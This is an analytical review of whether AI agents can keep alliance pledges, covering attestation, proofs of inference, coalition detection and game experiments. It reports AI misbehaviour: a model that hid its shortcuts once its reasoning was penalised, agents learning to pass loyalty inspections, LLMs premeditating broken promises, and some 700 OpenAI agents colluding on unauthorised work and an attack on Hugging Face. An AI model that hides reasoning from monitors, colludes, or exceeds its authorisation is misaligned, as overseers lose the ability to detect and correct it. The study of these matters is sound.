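| Whether the program B showed is the one it runs | B replaces the program before the attack |
| Whether that program will stay the same | The program acts differently in a situation that A never considered |
| What the program will do in new situations | B's owner has promised X to switch it off |
| Whether B has made a conflicting deal | B makes no deal but runs a program that stands aside |

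### Is this the program that is running?

Attestation comes closest to answering this question. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system cannot read. When a program starts there, the processor can record a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The processor signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A can compare this hash with that of the program it inspected. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check is evidence that the remote machine started with the approved software in a genuine protected environment. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how far A trusts the manufacturer.

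Attestation technology exists but is not yet ready for this use. Chip designers including NVIDIA, Huawei and Google had built or announced versions of it by mid-2025, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and the UK AI Security Institute had used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would be one to four years before fingerprints of a model's weights and code could reliably show that the model in use was the one evaluators had tested. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described attestation as better suited to tasks on a single AI chip than to verifying the training of the largest models, which takes many chips working together.

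More basically, these protections guard against hostile software but not against someone who can open the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that cloud companies therefore offer them jointly with chip makers, since a customer also has to know where the machine is and who controls it. In an alliance, the machine's owner is the one likely to cheat. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself, although fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production. Allies could put their agents in a neutral company's data centre, but they would then depend on that company in wartime.

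B could instead supply a mathematical proof that a particular output came from a particular model. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the model's weights, which would suit allies that are also commercial rivals. But these proofs have been slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a system called zkLLM needed 986 seconds of preparation and then 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model's calculation. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 of proving.

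Newer methods are much faster. In October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reported a time of 130.6 seconds for a model of the same size on a 512-token test, counting only the parts of the calculation that the method covers. In the same paper, a model 104 times larger than the smallest took only 8.3 times as long.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster approach that reveals the values along a path through the network, with evidence that they belong to the recorded calculation. The partner can check such a proof in about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

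A proof that B ran the agreed program concerns a calculation that has already happened. If the program's output was to stay out of the war, B could prove that the output was genuine. A would then know that B had not switched programs, but A would still be fighting alone.

### Will the program stay the same?

An attestation report describes a program as it was when it started. A can request a new report every hour and check whether the fingerprint has changed, but a report cannot stop B's owner from changing the program or switching off the machine. The owner is in much the same position as a new government that inherits a treaty it did not want.

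A missing report would also be hard to interpret. B's reports would stop if X opened its attack by striking B's data centre, or if B's owner deserted the alliance. A would have only minutes to work out which had happened, at the time it most needed to know whether B was still fighting.

Honest allies have the same problem as copy-checking programs, because ordinary updates also change the fingerprint. Allies could agree to delay each update until every member approves it, but they would then improve more slowly than X, and each member would have to judge whether the new version would still keep the promise.

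Further training can change a model's behaviour without leaving any obvious mark in its weights. Ansari finds that safeguards inside a model do not survive fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower set of examples, while controls outside the model can. This suggests that allies should secure their promises with controls outside the model where possible. Retraining an ally might erase a habit of loyalty it learned earlier, but would not remove a deposit held by a neutral party.

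### What will it do in a crisis that nobody has tested?

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that governing an agent requires "capability attestation" as well as knowing that it runs on verified hardware. An agent can have a genuine, exact fingerprint of its ally's neural network and still have no idea what the network will do.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why agents can't simply read each other's weights. A large network has too many weights for another network to take as input, and individual weights have no clear meaning. Different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code, which a language model can interpret for their partners. They tested this in simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents must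 cooperate to collect food.

Reading an ally's code doesn't always reveal what it will do. By Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, such as always helping an attacked ally. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, as DupocBot shows, and allies could write their programs in a restricted form that makes the proof easy. But even a short program that sends help "if X has attacked" needs a way to recognise an attack, which for most real events would probably be a neural network.

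Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested what language models do when they write such programs for each other to read. Two agents, both running on Kimi K2, each wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game. They then saw each other's program and the results, wrote new programs, and repeated this for ten matches. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the players collected coloured coins on a grid. A player gained a point for a coin of its own colour and lost two whenever its opponent took one of that colour.

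The researchers told some agents simply to score as highly as possible, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive if it helped. Only the agents allowed to deceive wrote feints regularly, meaning code that another language model, GPT-4o, judged to be mainly designed to mislead its reader. The feints brought little benefit, since the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. The agents that avoided deception lost only a few points to the others, and they often wrote defences against tactics in their opponents' previous programs.

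Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also estimated which kind of agent would spread if high scorers became more common. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either honest or deceptive agents could be stable.

The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. By then, the agents were mostly adapting between matches to what they had already seen. After years of peace, allies might also inspect each other less and rely more on past behavior, which would be dangerous if war were the first time an ally could gain by deserting.

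These results are encouraging about short programs that agents hand over for inspection, but they show less about the agents themselves. Each player could read the program its opponent had written for a match, but could not inspect the language model that would write the next one. The games also had only two players, so neither could abandon an ally by making a separate peace.

To judge the agent itself, A would need tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help agents reason about each other, but list this as future work.

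### Has the ally made another deal?

B could run exactly the program it showed and still betray A if B's owner has promised X to switch B off on the day of the attack. A second agent working for the same owner could also have made the deal with X. Attestation can show that a certain program is running on a certain machine, but it can't rule out other programs running elsewhere.

A secret deal between AI agents might leave signs in their internal activity. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) looked for groups of agents whose activity is unusually closely related. For each pair, they estimated mutual information, which measures how much one agent's internal state reveals about the other's. They then looked for the way to divide the agents where these links were weakest.

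In the main experiment, twelve small neural networks belonged to three groups of four. Each network earned a reward for choosing the same action as the rest of its group, and a bonus for matching a particular partner. The method's first division kept every group intact in four of five runs and misplaced one network in the other. Further divisions found all six pairs of partners in every run.

The method also detected a change of sides. When two networks swapped groups partway through training, average rewards fell briefly and then returned to their previous level. Later rewards would not have revealed the swap, but the internal activity showed the new groups in all five runs.

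Berg and colleagues then tried the method on unconnected agents that behaved alike. They trained twelve networks separately, in three sets, with one fixed model for each set to imitate. Networks in the same set agreed 98.4% of the time. Two standard methods based only on behaviour detected three coalitions, although none existed. The internal measure correctly showed no clear grouping when each network received different inputs during the measurement, but it also showed the false coalitions when all the networks received the same inputs.

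This is a serious limitation for allied agents, which would all be watching the same crisis. In the main experiment, members of a group also received a common signal that other groups did not, so the method may partly have been detecting shared information. It might struggle to distinguish two loyal allies that had exchanged intelligence about X from two conspirators.

Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it read short texts about four people. When a text divided the people into two teams, the model's internal activity separated the teams correctly in all five sets of prompts. But when a text named Alice and Bob as one team and then described Alice working closely with Carol, the activity followed the stated teams rather than the cooperation. If this held for real agents, a public alliance could hide a private one from this kind of inspection. But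 the experiment involved one small model reading about people, not several agents making deals.

The greatest obstacle is access, because A would need to see inside both B and X to find a secret deal between them, and X would be very unlikely to agree. The method is more promising for detecting a plot between two members of the alliance, if all members have opened their systems to inspection. Even then, the experiments did not test networks that were trying to hide their connections. Berg and colleagues recommend the method as a screening tool to help investigators decide where to look more closely, and say that it cannot establish collusion or intent by itself.

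### When passing the inspection becomes the aim

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and their developers read it for signs of trouble. An ally could read it too, and might find that an agent was considering desertion. Reasoning in plain language is much easier to follow than a model's weights. Google DeepMind's safety team reports in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that models tend by default to reason in language people can understand. The team has built a tool to measure how legible the reasoning is, and it tests whether models could evade a monitor. It also thinks it is important to prepare for losing this source of information.

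A training accident at Google shows one way that inspecting an AI ally could fail to show what it will do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which could have looked like a great improvement, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

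The model learned to mention fewer shortcuts because it was penalised for mentioning them, although nobody had told it to hide anything. An alliance could unintentionally put the same pressure on its members. If it expelled every agent whose reasoning contained doubts about the alliance, owners would retrain their agents until the doubts stopped appearing, and some of those agents would still be willing to desert. More generally, unwanted behaviour can remain in a model after it has passed its tests and experts have examined its internal workings.

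This can make inspection worse than useless if A doesn't know the inspection's limits. Suppose A thinks B is 55% likely to be loyal. In the opening example, A needed to be 60% sure of B before it resisted X, so without an inspection it would stand aside and get −2. B then passes an inspection that A believes catches 70% of disloyal agents and never accuses a loyal one. A becomes 80% sure of B and decides to resist. If A is right about the inspection, resisting is worth about 4 on average. But if disloyal agents have learned to pass every time, B is still only 55% likely to be loyal, and resisting is worth −3.5 on average, which is worse than the −2 A would have got without inspecting B.

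A poor inspection can still be useful. With these numbers, A gains by trusting an ally that passes if the inspection actually catches more than about 19% of disloyal agents. The inspection must catch more of them if the alliance attracts disloyal applicants, as it might if members had access to each other's plans. If only 40% of applicants were loyal, it would have to catch more than 56% of the disloyal ones.

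Governments have a similar problem with promises, which a disloyal ally can make as easily as a loyal one. Fearon's sunk costs help because a state that plans to desert has less to gain from incurring them. An inspection separates loyal agents from disloyal ones only if disloyal agents find it harder to pass, and training agents to pass the inspection removes that difference. A could keep some of its tests secret so that B's owner could not train B to pass them. A could also build disloyal agents of its own and count how many its inspectors catch, although X or B might be better at hiding disloyalty than A is at imitating it.

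## How today's AI agents keep and break promises to one another

An agent that can't verify what its ally will do has to rely on what the ally says. Researchers have tested how reliable such statements are by putting language models into games where they can make promises and break them without penalty. The same model may keep most of its promises in one game and break almost all of them in another, so there is no single rate for AI agents to compare with the 60% to 75% of promises that states kept in wartime.

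### Planned and unplanned betrayal

An agent that breaks a promise may have lied from the start or changed its mind later. To tell these apart, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, divided each round of a game into three steps. An agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would announce. It then read the announcements of the agents before it and made its own. Finally, it saw all the announcements and chose its real action. The researchers counted a broken promise as premeditated if the agent's private plan had differed from its announcement.

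Each group had five agents, all running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, and played ten rounds. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others. They could read these ratings when making their next plan.

Three of the six games resemble situations that allies face. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally, so each does better by ordering the expensive meal. Each gets 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive meal, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. In the Weakest Link, effort reduces a player's own reward, and everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses unless one player accepts a lower reward.

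| Game | What it resembles | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link | Stag Hunt | Claude 0%, GPT 15.3% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Buck-passing | GPT about 29%, Claude 61.9% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | GPT 96.7%, Llama 98.4% |

The low rates of broken promises in the Weakest Link are encouraging for an alliance against an open aggressor, where each member wants to fight if the others will. But GPT-5.2 became reliable only over time, breaking 57% of its promises in the first round of that game and 11% in the last. If an agent's four partners act independently, all four would keep their word only 3% of the time in the first round, compared with 63% in the last. Allies may face only one attack, so they may not get ten rounds to become reliable.

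In the Diner's Dilemma, more than 96% of the promises that GPT and Llama broke were premeditated. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT's broken promises were. GPT usually planned to do what it announced, then did something else after hearing from the other players. It also broke promises more often as the game went on, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its learning that others would volunteer. Stalin similarly counted on France to hold out against Germany.

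An ally that could read GPT's private plans would therefore have foreseen nearly all its betrayals in one game and almost none in the other. Even in the first game, the plans are text the model wrote and may not reflect the calculations that produced its choice.

Some broken promises helped the other agents. Llama usually broke its word in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing that it would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Its groups averaged 2.99 per agent, almost the best joint result, while GPT's groups all ordered the expensive meal and got 2. This kind of unreliability could still harm an alliance, because if an ally says it will stay out of a war but secretly means to fight, its partners may decide that resistance is hopeless.

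The prompts told every agent to make a strategic decision that maximised its own outcome. An owner who wanted an agent to honour its alliances would instruct it differently, so the experiment is a better guide to agents whose owners care only about winning. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for agents in real use.

### Partners built on different models

Shi and colleagues also had different models play together, and Llama did badly. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT agents, it averaged 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, as if their announcements were commitments. The others ordered the expensive meal whatever Llama had announced.

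The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, although the others' broken promises were visible to Llama each time. Llama did worse when it announced last, because hearing the others first gave it more false promises to act on. The gaps were much smaller in games such as the Weakest Link, where one player's trust did not directly enrich the others.

Claude and GPT agents treated each other differently. In the first round, about 90% of the time, both said they would order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were openly announcing the expensive meal, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2 because they had become honest but not cooperative. Partners can plan more easily around an ally that admits it will not fight, but they still have to fight without it.

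Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* that groups built on a single model can be more stable. They let six agents sort themselves into groups to answer questions. In each round, each agent compared its group with the alternatives and could move if it preferred another. They called the arrangement stable if no agent wanted to move.

| Agents | Stable outcomes | Questions answered correctly |
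|---|---|---|
| All Claude 3 | 81.2% | 74% |
| All GPT-4 | 78.5% | 76% |
| All Llama 3 | 62.3% | 68% |
| Two of each | 73.2% | 81% |

These results come from a prompt that led the agents through each group's abilities and the burden of coordination. With a plain prompt, the mixed agents reached a stable arrangement only 41.8% of the time and were less likely to give the same answer when asked the same question again. In one episode, an agent kept joining and leaving the same group because its preferences were inconsistent. An ally can therefore be unreliable without being disloyal, and deposits or other penalties for desertion would do little to prevent this.

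The groups were probably not worth joining. Under the formula and ability scores that Guo and colleagues published, each agent would have received between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and no more than 0.19 in a pair, because coordination reduced the payoff so much. An agent that followed the formula would have left every group. The experiment is better evidence of how consistently these models, all from 2024, state a preference than of how loyal they are. The agents also made no promises and had no common enemy.

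### Whether to attack first

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested distrust more directly. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. An agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. Outcomes are ranked the same way in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this game the victim had no chance to retaliate.

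Four models played 20 games in each of four versions, making 320 games. In the basic version, two agents played without knowing how long the game would last. The other versions added a third agent, let the two agents send public messages, or told them that there would be exactly ten periods. Chupilkin reports the totals and the changes for each model, which imply the following rates of war:

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents with messages | Two agents, known end |
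|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 42.5% | 100% |

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. GPT-5 Mini kept the peace in a quarter of its two-agent games, as would happen if each agent held back half the time. Three such agents would all hold back in only one game in eight, so 87.5% of their games would end in war, not far below the actual 95%. The same calculation for all four models gives an average war rate of 71%, ten points below the actual average. That gap suggests that the agents also became more willing to attack. Sonnet clearly did, since it had never attacked when it faced only one opponent.

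The three agents in this game could not exchange messages, and two of them could not agree to defend each other against the third. The increase therefore doesn't show that three agents are worse at forming alliances.

War was much less common in the games that allowed messages, even though the messages were not binding. Chupilkin attributes this to the agents using messages to signal peaceful intentions and build trust. Some GPT-5 agents even proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it one period ahead. But the timing of the wars counts against this explanation. Agents could not read any messages until the second period, and 33 of the 34 wars in these games began in the first, as did 51 of the 52 wars in the games without messages. Almost all the reduction in wars therefore came before any agent had read a message. Knowing that they would be able to talk may have made the agents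 more willing to try peace, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made the game seem more cooperative.

Holding back also remained risky. About 31% of the agents that never attacked were attacked by the other side in the basic version, compared with about 23% in the version with messages. Most of the wars that messages seem to have prevented would have begun with both agents attacking at once.

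When the agents knew the game would last ten periods, every game ended in war, and 60 of the 80 did so in the first period. Many agents reasoned backwards from the end. No one can punish an attack made in the tenth period, so an agent should attack then. If the other side is bound to attack in the tenth period, an agent loses nothing by attacking in the ninth, and so on back to the first. By this reasoning, an alliance between agents with a known retirement date could fail long before that date, unless they care about what happens afterwards.

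The agents' explanations sound like game theory textbooks. One Gemini agent said it would use "backward induction", the technical name for this reasoning. Language models learn from texts that contain the standard answers to such games, so they may be recalling an answer instead of weighing the risks. The results are still worth considering, since an agent in a real crisis would have learned from the same texts. But a real crisis wouldn't come with a ranking of the outcomes, and an agent might not recognise it as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

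### Opposing a rising power

Language models advise balancing against a rising power, which is also the textbook response. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 100 scenarios about alliances, asking what a particular country should do. Every question offered balancing and one alternative: buck-passing, seeking dominance, or bandwagoning (siding with the threatening power).

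All seven models recommended balancing more often than any other option to each of the five large countries the researchers examined closely, partly because balancing was the only option in every question. Gemini 1.5 Pro differed most from the rest. It was the least likely to recommend balancing to China, Britain and Russia, and it recommended buck-passing more often than the other models did. A model faces no consequences for giving such advice. If a government asked the same models what its neighbours should do, they would probably recommend balancing, and the government could still leave its neighbours to balance alone.

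The board game Diplomacy is closer to the real problem. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and no agreement is binding. Only one can win outright, but each needs allies to make progress, so players must constantly decide when to join or leave a coalition.

The best-known AI system for Diplomacy is Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. It combined a small language model with a separate planning system and played at a human level. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis found Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy, not better communication. An agent can evidently do well at the game without being especially good at managing allies.

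Duffy and colleagues built a version of the game Diplomacy that ordinary language models can play without special training. They had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The players privately rated one another on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and they usually became more hostile to a player as its forces grew, which is the attitude that balancing requires. But OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as it built a large army. An expansionist agent with similar skill might keep a coalition from forming against it.

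o3's alliances may also have held it back. In games without negotiation, o3 beat the model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, territory and speed of victory. With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points, small enough to be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, its promises had some influence on its behavior even though nobody enforced them. Alternatively, Kimi K2 may have gained more from negotiation than o3 did.

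The models made promises, schemed and betrayed one another in Diplomacy without any special training. Duffy and colleagues compared the reliability and aggressiveness of four of them. They found that each behaved in a characteristic way against similar opponents, but some changed their strategies dramatically against stronger ones. An ally's conduct towards weak opponents may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do when a powerful one threatens it. Promises in Diplomacy also differ from defence pacts. Players make many small promises about their next moves and expect some to be false, while a state may have to honour a pact once in a generation, at the risk of its own survival.

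Another experiment by the same researchers shows how easily some agents change their minds about an enemy. In a game where every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve its standing. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or sympathy. A message disguised as an official command worked about as often as the best of these methods and changed attitudes more than twice as much. All the players Turkey addressed ran on one small model, Mistral-Small, and the researchers measured their declared attitudes, not whether they went on to help Turkey. Even so, an alliance is hard to rely on if one clever message can persuade its members that an aggressor is a friend.

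Researchers know less about how language models negotiate in the board game Diplomacy than about which models win. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies of language models in the game emphasise final results, and that models can negotiate quite differently from people. Evidence about human players may therefore be a poor guide to coalitions of AI agents.

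### The same model with different values

An owner can make an agent a worse ally without replacing its model. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated community with three factories. Each agent had to consume a certain amount of resources every day to survive. It could choose where to work, send messages, give resources away or attack others to take theirs. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one human value at a time.

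When researchers removed benevolence from the agents, the population quickly collapsed. In one case, an agent picked out a weaker neighbour, sent it misleading messages to lower its guard and then attacked. When the researchers strengthened benevolence, agents gave away resources when asked for help. As more agents lost the value, the community's condition worsened abruptly at the point where about a quarter lacked it, so a coalition with a few such members might seem sound until it gained one or two more.

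Cooperation and survival did not always go together. Agents more attached to tradition cooperated more and shared resources more equally, but their communities were slightly smaller. In one message, an agent invited another to attack together, so cooperation was not always defensive.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately made resources scarce, which made selfishness more harmful, and another language model, GPT-5, identified the deceptions and betrayals. They also changed the agents' values through instructions rather than training, so the results are weak evidence of how firmly GPT-4o holds any value. If a few lines of text can remove an agent's concern for others, its partners are relying on whoever writes its instructions, which is a problem for an alliance.

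### Cooperation without enforcement

The largest known case of AI agents helping one another happened outside any game. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began cooperating through a shared message board on projects nobody had authorised. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents treated each other.

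Each agent had its own task and was not obliged to help the others. An agent could have used the others' discoveries without contributing anything, but METR did not notice any such free-riding. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, because the results would be useful to the group. Based on Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances, one would expect agents to sacrifice much less for the group.

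One less willing agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent mentioned fairness in its reasoning and seems to have decided to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it did. A third agent, the first to propose a certain kind of risky test, cancelled its own test when it judged the danger to its task too great.

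The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose. Those recruiting volunteers looked for agents that had almost used up their computing budgets, and several volunteers believed they would fail anyway. An allied state that resists an aggressor usually has much more to lose. The agents also shared an interest in the findings, so the experiments did not show whether they would have helped partners with opposing goals.

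Similarity may explain much of the cooperation. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model. Some had also been trained to collaborate with other agents, according to one researcher METR interviewed, which could also explain their behaviour. Neither explanation would apply to an alliance between agents from rival companies. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes and may have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was.

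The agents meant well but still caused confusion. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted a message under someone else's name and set off a response that nobody wanted. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages so that others could check who had sent them, and at least 19 had published keys by the end of 13 July. One agent that received a signed message seems to have acted on it without checking the signature.

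## Whether firmer commitments favour the defenders or the aggressor

Even if AI agents find a way to bind themselves to their promises, they may not balance against an aggressor better than states do, because an expansionist agent X would have the same tools for keeping promises as its victims. The OpenAI agents that METR studied helped each other generously, and many of them used that cooperation to attack Hugging Face. Duclaux and colleagues found that their programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other. They also call this cooperation "collusion" and expect to see it in the most advanced language models.

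### What the defenders gain

Binding pledges could prevent a war by convincing X that it would lose. Suppose X gains 20 by attacking a coalition that falls apart and loses 15 by attacking one that holds. It attacks whenever it thinks the coalition is less than 57% likely to hold. As in the earlier example, three members that are each 80% reliable have only a 51% chance of all keeping their pledges, so X attacks. If the three can't break their pledges, and X knows this, X expects to lose 15 by attacking and leaves them alone.

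Peaceful agents may need binding pledges most. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 consistently signalled restraint and then showed it, at least in the open-ended games. This made it credible, but the credibility didn't help it, because opponents could count on it to stay passive. A binding pledge would let an agent like this stay restrained in ordinary disputes and still be certain to resist an invasion.

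Being able to check on an ally should also reduce the fear of desertion. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) give the example of Alice, who could entrust $100,000 to an AI from a company called Bobble. An honest AI would earn $50,000 for Alice and Bobble to share, and a dishonest one would take everything. Alice expects theft, so she keeps her money. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first, there is an equilibrium in which the AI is honest 93% of the time and Alice checks it five times in six. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap simulation allows an outcome that is better for both players.

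This result assumes that the simulation shows exactly what the AI will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) let the AI randomise in a way that Alice can't predict, so she learns only how likely it is to cheat. Its owner then does best by making it just honest enough for her to trust it. In the opening example, where A needed an ally that was 60% reliable, B could make itself exactly 60% loyal. A would then get −2 on average whether it resisted or not, so it would gain nothing by inspecting B.

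A could do better by committing only part of its forces without letting B know. In a version of the game that gives Alice a similar option, the AI must be honest roughly 88% of the time to earn her full trust, compared with 83% without the option. Both sides benefit in that version if simulation requires few enough resources.

### Pledges that carry themselves out

A pledge that nobody can stop during a crisis will also be carried out when the crisis is a false alarm. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's operators had about a minute to intervene and trusted the system.

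Suppose five agents promise to fight as soon as any one of them reports an attack by X, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given year. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22%. If the pledge requires reports from three members, and their errors are independent, the chance of three false alarms in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. But if the agents are copies of one model, they could all make the same mistake, and X could disable three members' sensors before it attacked.

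The danger is greater if X has allies too. Suppose two coalitions each promise to fight if the other attacks first, and a confused exchange of cyberattacks leaves each side with records indicating that the other did. Both pledges take effect, and the members follow one another into war as the powers did in 1914. A government could still hold back if it received better evidence in time, but an agent with an irrevocable pledge would have to fight.

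The members could reduce this danger by making their response gradual. The pledge might begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as cutting X off from the members' computers, and require stronger evidence before each harsher step. It could also let the members cancel the pledge by unanimous agreement. Such a pledge would give X more time to make small gains, so the members would be giving up some deterrence in exchange for protection against mistakes.

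### An aggressor that binds itself first

X could use the same tools to make threats. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on what others have committed to. Smart contracts, blockchain programs that even their creators can't alter, could make such commitments possible.

In one example from *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021), one player has a coin and may give it to a second player, who can then start a nuclear war that would destroy both. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin because the second would never carry out the threat. If the second player can commit in advance to starting the war unless it gets the coin, the first player hands it over. The paper proves that being able to make such a contract makes a player a Stackelberg leader, a term for a dominant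 firm that chooses its strategy first and leaves its competitors to adapt.

X could use this power to prevent a coalition from forming. Suppose it commits to attacking any agent that signs a pact against it, before the pact can take effect. C would get −20 if it faced X's attack alone and −2 if it stayed out of the pact, so it doesn't sign. X never has to carry out the threat, so making it doesn't reduce X's payoff.

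A single conditional threat can also control several parties. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, imagine a row of vendors selling identical popsicles to a customer who dislikes walking. If the walk to the next vendor takes away a tenth of the popsicle's value to the customer, competition keeps the first vendor's price at a tenth of that value. But the first vendor can commit to undercutting any rival that refuses to charge more than it does. The rivals comply, and the first vendor charges the customer the popsicle's full value. An aggressor might similarly force bystanders not to help its victim. Landis and Schwartzbach say that blockchains can't yet support the vendor's scheme, but that traders would have strong reasons to use it if they could.

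In *AI Arms and Influence*, language models often reasoned explicitly about commitment. Claude did so in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini also treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, while GPT-5.2 never did.

Careful design can remove some of these opportunities. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if such commitments, made in any order, leave its equilibria unchanged. They compare two systems for holding a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, the seller can use a commitment to make the buyer dispute the delivery of goods that arrived, and so lose a deposit. The other is resilient. Allies could look for a pact with this property, but checking for it is computationally very hard in general. The known efficient method covers only two players who can see each other's moves.

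A pact protects its members better if it is already in force. If A and B are certain to defend C, X's threat to attack only C has no effect. Whether firmer commitments favour the defenders or the aggressor therefore depends largely on which side commits first.

### Racing to commit

If early commitments bring an advantage, every agent has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this hurry could be disastrous for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would leave it worse off, and it makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. It therefore has an incentive to commit before it learns what others have committed to, even if it hasn't had time to think.

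Allies could ruin their own coalition in this way. Suppose A and B would gain 20 by resisting X together. If neither commits to a demand early, they split the gain evenly. If only one commits to demanding 12, the other settles for 8. If both do, their demands add up to 24 and no alliance forms. Each agent expects to gain by committing if it thinks the other is less than 20% likely to commit. If both think this, both commit and they get nothing.

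In the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, Yudkowsky answered that sensible agents would not reward such demands. An agent that considers 10 a fair share for the other side could accept a demand for 12 slightly less than five times in six. The other side would then average a little under 10, so it would have no reason to ask for more than 10. This works if both sides agree on what is fair. If B sincerely believes it deserves 12, perhaps because it would do more of the fighting, the alliance fails about one time in six even though nobody is bluffing.

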